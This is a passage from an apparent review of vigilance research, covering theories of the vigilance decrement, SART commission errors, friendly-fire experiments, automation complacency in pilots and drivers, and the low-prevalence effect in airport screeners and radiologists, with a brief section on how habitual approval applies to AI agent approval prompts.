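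*Underload* theories instead attribute the decline in detection to monotony. On this view, watching requires so little thought that people begin to respond automatically or think about other things. Grier and colleagues (2003) tested this by comparing an ordinary watch with one designed to encourage mindless routine, in which people pressed a button for every harmless case and held back for a target. Detection declined in both, and people rated them equally demanding and stressful. Grier and colleagues concluded that watching takes effort and is poorly described as mindless.

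Their result counts against the idea that watches are too easy, but it doesn't show that a mental resource has run out, because keeping one's mind on something dull can also be tiring. The success of Mackworth's phone call is hard to explain if the observers had no capacity left. A resource theorist could reply that they had some in reserve and the call prompted them to use it. Testing that reply would require a measure of the reserve that doesn't rely on performance on the watch.

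Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that periodically telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decline, and that the benefit depended on their cognitive ability.

In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed the *resource-control* theory to explain both effort and mind wandering. On this theory, the capacity for attention stays constant throughout a watch, but *executive control*, the ability to direct that capacity to the task, weakens. More and more of the capacity then drifts to the person's own thoughts. A phone call could bring attention back to the task at once because the capacity was never used up.

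The theory fits the rise in lapses better than simple exhaustion does. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) also cites experiments by Schwartzman and colleagues in which people reported more unrelated thoughts as their performance declined. But the theory doesn't yet explain why control weakens. A rise in unrelated thoughts also can't show whether the thoughts drew attention away from the task or arose because tiredness had already reduced it.

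Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed an *opportunity cost* theory that may explain the drift. According to the theory, the effort people feel while watching a pointer reflects the value of what they could be doing instead, and their attention shifts when something else seems more worthwhile. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in favour of motivational explanations like this one. People who were more motivated or interested showed smaller increases over time in mind wandering or use of other media, and their performance declined less.

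Motivation doesn't fully prevent the vigilance decrement. The wartime radar observers were looking for submarines that preyed on Allied shipping, and they still missed more blips as time passed. The theory could explain this if the chance of seeing a submarine in the next minute seemed too low to justify the effort. But researchers seldom measure how much people value the other things they could be doing, and without that measure the theory can explain almost any lapse after the fact.

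These explanations can all be partly right. Someone who has learned that targets are rare has less to gain from watching closely, so a stricter criterion and wandering thoughts could share a cause. A phone call may restore attention without changing how many targets that person expects. Lupiáñez and colleagues also think no single theory accounts for the decline.

### Does the task create the decline?

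Hancock (2013) argued in *In search of vigilance* that psychologists had misunderstood what they were measuring. People do not ordinarily stare at a pointer for two hours. In the laboratory, somebody else decides what counts as a target and requires them to keep looking for it. Hancock called the resulting decline *iatrogenic*, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. On this view, both the decline and the stress people report come from having to do an unnatural task, so designers should avoid creating jobs that consist of enforced watching.

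Vigilance researchers had worried about artificial tasks before. Klein and Feltmate recount a conversation in which Don Norman suggested changing experiments so that people made more false alarms, which would make signal detection theory easier to apply. Harry Jerison feared that this could remove the features that made the task a test of vigilance. Some methods now used to distinguish lapses from lost sensitivity involve this kind of change.

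Similar declines in other species suggest that human instructions aren't the only cause. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which rats and jumping spiders responded less as time passed, and caffeine reduced the decline in both. Dolphins, however, kept detecting target sounds for at least 120 hours, possibly because they can rest half the brain at a time. The animals didn't choose their tasks either, so these experiments don't fully answer Hancock's argument, but they make it harder to attribute the decline to the social pressure of being a volunteer.

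The radar patrols are better evidence against the claim that the laboratory creates the decline, because the problem appeared on patrol before Mackworth built the clock. They also support Hancock's practical advice, because the Air Force imposed the watching just as an experimenter would. A job can recreate laboratory conditions, and knowing that those conditions are unnatural does not help a screener on a long shift.

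Some long tasks produce little or no decline. The National Academies describe experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours. They missed many targets, but hardly more at the end than at the beginning. In another experiment, people who had practised a task over hundreds of trials until they could do it automatically also performed steadily.

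After reviewing the evidence in 1971, Broadbent concluded that detections do not decline over a watch when the target remains in view. A bag image that stays on the screen should therefore offer some protection against the decline, provided the screener's attention returns before they clear the bag.

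## Pressing a key by habit when a rare stop signal appears

In most of the watches described so far, people did nothing until they saw a target. A baggage screener also has to respond to harmless bags, usually with the same key press, which can become a habit. *Oops!* (Robertson, Manly and colleagues, 1997) introduced a test built around such habits, the *Sustained Attention to Response Task* (SART). People see digits from 1 to 9 in quick succession and press a key for every digit except 3.

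The target is the 3, the digit people have to catch. It makes up 25 of the 225 digits, or one in nine. Each digit appears for a quarter of a second, then a crossed circle covers the spot for 0.9 seconds before the next digit. The test lasts just over four minutes, and the experimenters ask people to give speed and accuracy equal weight. Someone who presses the key for a 3 makes a *commission error*, which means they make the routine response when they should have withheld it. A screener who clears a bag with a weapon in it makes the same kind of mistake.

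In the 1997 study, 17 healthy people pressed on an average of 4.0 of the 25 stop digits, or 16%, while patients with brain injuries pressed on 7.6. Healthy people in later studies have often exceeded that 16%. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016) gives 30–50% as the normal range. In a 90-second phone version described in *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild*, people pressed on about 65% of stop trials.

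People speed up before they make an error. In the 1997 study, healthy people's last four presses before an error averaged 328 milliseconds, compared with 377 before a 3 they correctly did not press for. After an error, they slowed to 363 milliseconds.

Despite the test's name, these errors are mostly not a vigilance decrement. Robertson and colleagues found no reliable change in errors or speed over the four minutes. Longer sessions can produce a decrement, but it differs from the usual one, in which responses tend to slow. Edgar (2020), in *Real life does not always get in the way*, notes that people doing tasks like the SART often press faster and make more commission errors as time passes.

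### Making stop signals rarer

In Manly, Robertson and colleagues' *The absent mind* (1999), 15 people did the task with the stop signal, the digit 3, appearing at three rates. They pressed for 13% of the 3s when 3s made up half the digits, 26% when they made up 22%, and 33% when they made up 11%. They also pressed faster as the 3s became rarer. Short rests after every 45 digits made no detectable difference, so the rarity of stop signals mattered more than the length of the run.

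In 2016, Wilson and colleagues showed students pictures of two military robots, one meaning "press" and the other "don't press", and told them before each run how common each would be. The stop picture appeared on 50%, 35%, 20% or 5% of trials. At 5%, the 28 students included in the analysis wrongly pressed on around 70% of the stop pictures. This figure is rough because each student saw only about ten stop pictures in that run.

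Errors rose more steeply as stop pictures became very rare. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a habit may take over once the share of "press" trials passes a threshold, but the curve would look similar without a threshold if errors rose steadily with the odds against a stop picture. Cutting the share of stop pictures from 20% to 5% raises those odds from 4:1 to 19:1, a much bigger jump than cutting it from 50% to 35%.

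### Lapses or haste

Robertson and colleagues interpret the errors as lapses of attention. The digits appear at a steady pace, so someone who isn't paying attention can keep pressing in time without noticing which digit is on the screen. In their brain-injured patients, SART errors were related to scores on two other tests of sustained attention, but not to scores on three tests that supposedly require people to suppress a response. They conceded that they had no pure measure of response suppression.

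Manly and colleagues linked failures to stop with absent-mindedness in everyday life. People who described themselves as absent-minded pressed for 8.3 of the 25 stop digits on average, while people who rarely had such lapses pressed for 4.6. In an easier version, half the digits were stop digits and people could rest after every ten. Both groups averaged about two errors. So the absent-minded people could withhold a press when they had frequent reminders, although with so few errors, a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

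William Helton and colleagues attribute most of the errors to haste. After many presses in a row, people prepare the next one before the digit appears, and by the time they recognise a 3 it is too late to stop the press. Wilson and colleagues, who include Helton, describe a model by Peebles and Bothell in which people switch between two strategies, either to "click" as soon as anything appears or to "check" which digit it is first. Each quick, correct press makes them more inclined to click, and each error makes them more inclined to check. When eight digits in nine require a press, they usually click.

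Both accounts predict that people press faster before an error and make more errors when stop signals are rare, so neither result shows which account is right. The two sides also agree that people usually see the 3, and they mainly dispute why the press was already under way. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which people were aware of 99.1% of their errors, and Manly and colleagues mention that people often exclaim "Oops!" after making one.

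Students' reports of their own thoughts give some support to the idea that haste, rather than mind wandering, causes these errors. In the 2016 experiment, students reported more thoughts about the task when stop pictures were rarer, and those who reported more mind wandering did not make more errors. But they were asked about their thoughts only after each four-minute run, when they could have forgotten a lapse of a second or two. Making a lot of mistakes would also give them more reason to think about the task.

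### Waiting before the press

Slowing people's responses reduces errors, as expected if haste is the problem. Head and Helton did this by making people move a mouse pointer to the digit before clicking. Wilson, de Joux, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program*, also compared a version with this movement to the usual one. They concluded from people's performance and reported thoughts that the movement gives people time to stop rather than making them more engaged. However, the extra time could also let people whose attention has wandered refocus while the digit is still on the screen.

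Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, tried to rule out that possibility. They showed each digit for only 50 milliseconds, about the shortest time in which people can reliably recognise one. A dense pattern of lines then replaced it, to prevent people from using a lingering image of the digit. Anyone whose attention was elsewhere at that moment couldn't see the digit later, so waiting shouldn't have helped them. One group of about 20 people could press at once. A similar group had to wait until the pattern changed, 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared.

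People who could press at once mistakenly pressed for 38% of the 3s, compared with 26% for those who had to wait. The delay made people less ready to press but did not detectably change their sensitivity (d′). Bedi and colleagues describe people in the ordinary task as "trigger happy" and think they rarely, if ever, fail to perceive the digit.

Two other groups had the reverse task and pressed only for a 3. Their d′ averaged more than 4, which by a rough calculation means they caught at least about nine in ten of the 3s. The digits were therefore easy enough to recognise, and people missed many 3s only when pressing was the routine response.

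The experiment is good evidence that haste causes many of the errors, but it doesn't show that lapses are rare. Waiting for a signal may have kept people's minds on the task, which would prevent lapses rather than give people time to recover from them. Those who waited still pressed for a quarter of the 3s, even though they had nearly half a second to hold back.

The signal detection results also fit a simple change of criterion less well than Bedi and colleagues imply. If habitual pressing affected only people's readiness to press, d′ should have been about as high in the ordinary task as in the reverse one, but in the ordinary task it was only 2.7. We would expect a lower d′ if people sometimes pressed without using the digit, because they weren't paying attention or had decided to click without checking.

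Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) replied in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely*. They cite a 2008 study in which Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues measured a brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is thought to reflect how much processing the stimulus receives. This response was weaker when people made commission errors than when they correctly held back, and weaker when their minds wandered. In experiments by Megan deBettencourt and colleagues (2019), people also remembered the colours of items they had just seen less well if they had made an error on them. To check that the error itself wasn't disrupting memory, the researchers used changes in pressing speed to predict lapses and tested memory only after ordinary "press" trials.

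These studies suggest that people take in less of what's on the screen around the time of an error. They don't fully establish why, since people who deliberately choose speed may also take in less. Shelat and Giesbrecht accept that commission errors can have causes other than lapses, and recommend measures of attention that don't rely on those errors.

Lapses of attention and hasty pressing are compatible explanations, as Seli (2016) argues in *The Attention-Lapse and Motor Decoupling accounts of SART performance*. People may press faster when their attention drifts, and pressing fast leaves them less need to pay attention. Haste probably accounts for a large share of the errors, and lapses for some of the rest. Counting errors doesn't separate the two causes, so Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs*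 that people's scores be adjusted for how fast they press.

### Shooting at friends

Pressing a key for the wrong digit has no consequences. Wilson, Head and Helton (2013), in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, put the same task in a more serious setting. Thirteen adults with little firearms experience aimed a laser gun at a doorway, where an armed research assistant in a balaclava appeared every four seconds. A cap worn backwards meant an enemy, whom they had to shoot as quickly as possible, and a cap worn forwards meant a friend.

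The volunteers shot at 33% of friends when friends made up 11% of the appearances, and at 1% when friends made up 89%. The same people also did the digit task, pulling the gun's trigger instead of pressing a key. They made commission errors on 55% of stop trials when these were rare and on 2% when they were common. In both tasks, the people who fired faster when stop trials were rare also made more errors.

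The slower pace may be one reason people made fewer errors at the doorway than with digits, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The habit persisted even with four seconds between appearances, but the volunteers had much less time than that to decide because the assistant stayed in view for only about 1.5 seconds. They had also been told that both friends and enemies would be aiming at them.

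In *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014), students moved through a building and met armed people in nine places. They shot friends at similar rates when 11% and 50% of these people were enemies, and at a much higher rate when 89% were. Only seven students' results counted, and each met about four friends in the 89% condition, so the increase rests on about 28 encounters. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, report two experiments with the same designs and numbers of people as those in the 2014 paper, and they are probably the same experiments. The evidence that people shoot friends more often when friends are rare therefore seems to come from about 20 people, none of them tested as trained soldiers.

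Trained soldiers make these errors too. Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025), in *Examining cognition in action*, tested 356 US soldiers, most of whom did a drill with realistic rifles and life-size projected images. Each image lasted one second. Twenty-five showed an armed attacker and five showed an unarmed person. Soldiers at one base fired at 29% of the unarmed people, and those at another fired at 22%. The drill had no version in which unarmed people were common, so we can't tell how many of these errors were due to rarity.

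Soldiers who did better on the SART were slightly less likely to fire at unarmed people. The correlation was 0.18, so SART performance accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often soldiers made this error. Each soldier encountered only five unarmed people, so a single error changed the soldier's score by 20 percentage points. This coarse scoring may have hidden a stronger relationship. Even so, the SART would be a poor way to identify individual soldiers who are likely to shoot unarmed people.

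### Where an approval prompt differs

A person who answers an AI agent's approval prompts also makes the same response nearly every time, and can be ready to approve the next prompt before seeing it. Checking each prompt takes time and rarely changes the answer. Speed arguably has more benefit here than in the SART, because a quick approval lets the agent continue its work. In the SART, digits appear at a fixed rate, so pressing quickly doesn't end the test any sooner.

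People doing the SART nearly always know when they have wrongly pressed for a 3, and they slow down afterwards. Someone who approves a harmful command may lack this safeguard, because they may not find out for days, if ever. In Peebles and Bothell's model, clicking without checking would then still seem the better strategy.

But the error rates from the SART don't carry over to approval prompts. In the SART, a new digit appears every 1.15 seconds and people typically press within 0.4 seconds, with no chance to reconsider, whereas a prompt normally stays on the screen until someone answers it. The decision is also simpler in the SART, because anyone who recognises a 3 knows not to press. A reviewer can read a harmful command carefully and still not realise what it would do.

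Waiting 450 milliseconds helped in Bedi and colleagues' experiment because people could recognise the digit almost at once and needed only a little time to stop themselves from pressing the key. Half a second is too short to read a long command, and a longer delay gives a hasty approver time to read it but doesn't make them do so.

The SART is a closer match for someone who is answering a rapid series of short, familiar prompts and recognises the dangerous one just after approving it. Like the searchers who could correct a hasty key press, this person would benefit from being able to withdraw the approval, provided the agent hasn't already run the command.

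## Monitoring automation that almost never fails

A pilot monitoring an autopilot also looks for rare targets, which are failures of the autopilot. These failures become rarer as the automation improves. If an automatic system handles 90 of every 100 engine faults, it leaves ten for the pilot to catch. If engineers raise its reliability to 99%, it leaves only one.

Researchers call the resulting failure to notice *automation-induced complacency*. People might miss the machine's failures because they trust it too much, as the name suggests, because failures are rare, or because other work takes up their attention.

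### A simulated flight with several jobs

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a computer flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

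After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

The comparison between constant and changing reliability doesn't by itself show that a more reliable system is harder to monitor, because the constant level could be high or low. People may check less once a system becomes predictable. The periods of low reliability may have helped by making people distrust the automation, or by making its failures common for a while.

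When monitoring was their only task, people caught so many failures that rarity alone can't explain the misses in the full simulation. Steering and fuel management must have contributed to them. With so few misses in the monitoring-only condition, though, a small effect of rarity could have gone unnoticed.

In a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that constantly high reliability increased complacency, which they define as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Complacency in this sense can't explain why people miss failures, because it just means missing them. Explaining the misses requires separate evidence about what people believed or where they looked.

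Checking a reliable system less often may also be sensible. If it fails once an hour, someone who checks it every ten seconds makes about 360 checks for each failure. At one second per check, the checks take six minutes of each hour away from steering and managing fuel. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does and how much the other work suffers.

### One failure in a whole session

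A person who sees many failures in half an hour has little reason to believe that the automation is almost perfect. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore used a single failure, which came either early or late in a session. People doing several tasks at once were less likely to detect it when it came late.

By the time of the late failure, people had been on watch for longer, so a vigilance decrement could have set in. They had also seen the automation work for longer, which gave them more reason to expect no failure, and this resembles a low-prevalence effect. A rest just before the late failure would help to separate the two effects, since it could restore attention without changing what people had learned about the automation.

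Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested systems whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and part of the work examined whether they could detect a single failure over three sessions. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, describes what appear to be the same studies. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience. They also did worse when the monitoring was more complex.

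If people rested between sessions, time on watch alone would not easily explain the decline with experience. The decline is consistent with people learning to expect no failures, though they may also have grown bored with the task.

Single-failure experiments come closer to real work, but each person provides only one yes-or-no result. Suppose 12 of 20 people catch an early failure and 8 of another 20 catch a late one. The detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Retesting the same people doesn't fully solve the problem, because anyone who noticed the first failure now knows the system can fail.

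These experiments suggest that people catch a smaller share of failures as automation becomes more reliable, especially when they have other work to do. More reliable automation can still be safer overall, as with a better spam filter, because the drop in the number of failures can outweigh the rise in the share that people miss.

### Drivers with nothing to steer

Partially automated cars give ordinary drivers a similar job. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches for situations it can't handle. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people monitored the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and described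 the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

In 2019 the same researchers tested how the amount of monitoring affected 60 drivers' ability to spot hazards. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a foggy road and passed a stopped car every two or four seconds. About 5% of the stopped cars were dangerous because they stuck out into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one of these. Drivers caught fewer dangerous cars when stopped cars came more often, or when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on.

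Detection fell mainly between the first and second ten-minute periods. Across the four groups, the drop from the first period to the last ranged from 6% to 20%. False alarms fell too, and drivers became stricter about reporting a hazard. Part of this change may have come from drivers adjusting to hazards being rarer than in the practice drive, where 10% of the stopped cars had been dangerous.

The researchers also measured a loss of sensitivity, which they attributed to exhausted attention. But experiments on long watches have found that lapses can lower measured sensitivity even when perception is unchanged. Lapses were especially harmful in this task because each stopped car stayed visible for only a third of a second. A driver on a real road would usually have longer to see one.

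Neither experiment compared automated driving with ordinary driving, but Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) did in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, manual drivers' performance on the hazard task didn't change over time. Drivers of the automated car raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones.

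Rarity is a poor explanation for this difference, since drivers in both modes were looking for the same kind of hazard. Rare targets also tend to make people raise fewer false alarms, not more. Something about handing over the driving seems to have made the decline worse.

Extra work probably helps monitoring when it requires people to look at what they are monitoring and harms it when it draws their eyes away. That could explain why this result differs from that of the flight simulation, where extra work harmed monitoring. Steering a car keeps a driver's eyes on the road, where the hazards are, while managing fuel takes a pilot's eyes off the other gauges.

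Measurements of where drivers look support this explanation. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% when the car drove itself. In their own simulator study, 27 people made a ten-minute drive in each mode, passing billboards with company logos. They were more likely to look at the billboards during the automated drive and to recognise the logos afterwards. Their attention had moved to the roadside, but the study included no automation failures, so it didn't test whether this would make drivers miss one.

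Drivers may not notice that they are paying less attention. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University simulator study in which people drove about six kilometres. Those in the automated mode rated their awareness of the situation higher than manual drivers did, but travelled further before reacting to hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly emerged from behind a sign. Some of the extra distance may reflect the time needed to resume control, but the drivers' confidence was still misplaced.

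The decline also appears outside simulators. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a detection task to measure drivers' vigilance in four partially automated cars, including a Tesla Model 3. Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that Biondi's group found a steeper decline with automation than with manual driving. The task can safely track attention on public roads, but it doesn't measure how many real automation failures a driver would miss.

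Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the tasks in driving experiments and those that established the vigilance decrement, which is a good reason not to apply the 30% figure to motorists. In the busier version of the 2019 experiment, a dangerous car appeared about every 40 seconds, far more often than a driver should need to intervene in a reliable automated car.

### Approving an autopilot's decisions

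In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a task closer to answering an AI agent's approval prompts. For about 90 minutes, they watched an autopilot change an aircraft's altitude, speed, heading or flaps. They had to accept each change if it went in the same direction as the previous one and reject it otherwise. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

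People answered more slowly after longer gaps. By a rough calculation from the statistical model, they took about a quarter of a second longer after the longest gaps than after the shortest. They also moved their eyes less during longer gaps, which Ficarella and colleagues interpret as a sign of disengagement. Over the session, blinks became longer and more frequent, as if people were getting tired, but responses didn't slow.

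About 90% of the answers were correct, with no detectable decline over the session or after longer gaps. But this figure excludes unanswered changes, which made up about a tenth of the total. People probably didn't notice some of those, so the experiment can't show that detection stayed steady. Ficarella and colleagues also varied the time between decisions rather than the share of decisions that were wrong. A reviewer who has to reject one decision in 1,000 may perform very differently.

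### Separating rarity from trust and divided attention

Bailey found that people placed more trust in more reliable systems, and that people with greater trust monitored less well. Trust could have caused the poor monitoring. But more reliable systems also fail less often, so people could have missed failures because they were rare, even if trust had no effect on monitoring.

Trust alone doesn't always determine how closely people monitor automation. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated car that let them watch YouTube videos while it drove. On one drive, the car twice swerved towards the middle lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell at once and took time to recover. They watched the road more during the failure but less again as soon as it ended, while their trust was still low.

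This result may not apply to subtle failures, because a strong swerve is easy to notice. Ebinger and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether drivers who trust automation more monitor it less. Still, their experiment is a reason not to use a trust questionnaire to measure attention.

A second automatic aid could help people catch the first one's failures, but only if the second is dependable. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined this in simulated air traffic control, with one aid that took over more of the controller's work and another that took over less. Having both could help when the more extensive aid failed and the other kept working, but could make detection worse when both failed.

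Divided attention has the clearest support as a cause of missed failures, because removing the other tasks in the 1993 simulation made monitoring efficient. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that shifting tasks between person and machine during a session improved monitoring. That result is harder to interpret, because taking over a task can both renew a person's attention to it and give them fresh practice with faults that the automation would otherwise handle.

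To isolate trust, experimenters need to change what people believe about a system without changing how often it fails. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) did this in simulated air traffic control by varying the reliability people expected, rather than the reliability they experienced, before a single failure. But people who expect high reliability also expect few failures, so this comparison can't fully separate trust in a machine from the expectation that targets are rare.

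A fuller test could use gauges whose needles sometimes enter a red zone and usually return within seconds. Experimenters would tell one group that an automatic system corrects the needles and the other that the needles normally settle by themselves. Both groups would know how often a needle stays in the red and would have to report each one that did. For half of each group, 1% of the needles that entered the red would stay there, and for the other half, 10% would. Half the people at each rate would also have to steer. Everyone would watch for the same length of time, so that a vigilance decrement couldn't be mistaken for an effect of rarity.

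A difference between the 1% and 10% rates in the group without automation would show the effect of rarity. A difference between the two groups at the same rate would show the added effect of belief in a machine. Comparing people who steer with those who don't would show how much divided attention harms detection, and eye tracking could reveal whether people had looked at the needles they missed. If steering harmed detection much more at 1% than at 10%, rarity would probably be leading people to give more attention to steering.

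## Trained screeners and radiologists in tests and at work

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or volunteers, and their misses harmed no one. Airport screeners and radiologists are trained to search, and a target they miss can kill someone. Training or high stakes might protect them from the low-prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement or both.

### Professionals tested with rare and common targets

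In 2013, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport screeners on images of bags. Wolfe reports that rarity affected them much as it affects untrained volunteers. According to Caruso and colleagues, the screeners got feedback on their answers only during a short block with many threats. That feedback may have helped them find the common threats. But they missed more of the rare ones even though they had no feedback then that could have made them stricter about what to call a threat.

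In 2011, Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in cytologists, who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. A single smear can contain many thousands of cells.

Feedback seems to matter for experts too. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups became stricter about reporting them if they received feedback, but neither group's criterion shifted significantly without it. Radiologists rarely get such feedback, so these experiments could suggest that the low-prevalence effect doesn't occur in their ordinary work.

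### Old mammograms in new patients' files

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the low-prevalence effect in the clinic of a large US hospital. They chose 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and birth dates, and added them to the normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists knew about the experiment but not which cases belonged to it. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on an inserted case learned at once that the patient wasn't real.

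Wolfe said in WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) that the original plan "would have turned out to be a felony" because it would have interfered with medical records that the hospital reports to the state.

The inserted cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after the last of them, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single test session of about three hours, with a prevalence of 50%. The results were:

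| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical work, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% |
| Test session, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms wasn't. Radiologists had missed 15 of the cancers in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Removing the cases that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic didn't change the pattern, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

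The 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because Evans and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, and some of the mammograms were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, when a radiologist had read them as normal. With only 50 cancers, the figure is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

Wolfe estimates that rarity could cause as many as half of all misses in breast screening. The estimate assumes that the chosen cancers are typical of those radiologists miss, and that rarity explains most of the gap between the 12% and 30% miss rates. The second assumption is open to challenge because the clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed fewer cancers there.

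That is a fair answer to the objection that radiologists tried harder in the test, but the consequences of their decisions also differed. Recalling a healthy woman in the clinic means anxiety and further tests for her, while in the test session neither a false alarm nor a missed cancer harmed a patient. Harmless false alarms might lead radiologists to flag doubtful cases more freely, whatever the prevalence, but harmless misses might have the opposite effect, so it is hard to say which way the criterion would shift. The ideal experiment would vary prevalence alone, but Evans and colleagues explain that they couldn't do this because radiologists would notice a 50% prevalence in the clinic at once, and would have to read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory test at 1%.

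The results still count against the idea that a lack of feedback protects radiologists from the low-prevalence effect. These radiologists had no feedback on the cancers they missed, but they had between five and 30 years' experience and knew that cancer was rare. Knowing the rate may have been enough to produce the effect, as with the students who knew how many blood cells were cancerous.

### How accuracy can stay the same while misses rise

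Ten years before the mammogram experiment, David Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on where a reader draws the line between normal and suspicious, so their result need not contradict the later rise in misses from 12% to 30%.

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. A reader who becomes stricter moves down the same curve, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. This chance is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

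Suppose a radiologist scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks and recalls every woman who scores above 50. Four women with cancer score 90, 70, 58 and 55, and four healthy women score 57, 40, 30 and 10. The radiologist catches all four cancers and recalls one healthy woman. If we pair each woman who has cancer with each healthy woman, the one with cancer has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 94%.

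Now suppose cancer becomes rare and the radiologist scores everyone ten points lower. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the area is still 94%. But two of the four cancers now score 48 and 45, so the radiologist misses both, while also avoiding the unnecessary recall.

A study that reports only the area under the ROC curve would find no effect here, even though the miss rate rose from zero to 50%. Evans and colleagues note that Gur's group later reanalysed its data and found that radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, in a way that fits a shift in criterion. Gur's null result is therefore compatible with the extra misses in the clinic if rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity.

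The mammogram results fit this explanation only roughly. The estimated d′ was about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in the clinic, while c rose from about −0.3 to 0.2. If only the criterion had moved, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. They fell only to 20%, so the radiologists flagged ten of the 50 healthy cases in the clinic instead of the expected five. By a rough calculation, the difference in d′ is uncertain by about 0.6 either way, so it could easily be due to chance. Or busy radiologists may have read less carefully in the clinic than in a quiet test session.

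Evans says in AuntMinnie's *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer* that radiologists miss cancers when cancer is rare because they see something, decide that it probably isn't cancer and don't report it. That would mean they apply a stricter criterion to what they have looked at. But the experiment didn't track their eyes, so they may never have looked at some of the cancers they missed.

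### Fictitious weapons in real bags

Airports have a routine way to insert known targets into ordinary work. *Threat image projection* is software that adds images of fictitious threats to X-ray images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

1. The software selects a bag at random and overlays a stored image of a threat, such as a gun, on the bag's X-ray image.
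2. The screener decides whether to flag the bag. At the airport they studied, screeners had 20 seconds, and they had to mark the item and say what kind of threat it was.
3. The software records a hit or a miss and shows the screener that the threat was fictitious.
4. Someone screens the bag again, in case it also contains a real threat.

For suitcases that go in the hold, some systems can insert an image of an entire fictitious bag. This wouldn't work at a checkpoint, where the screener can see the passengers and their luggage.

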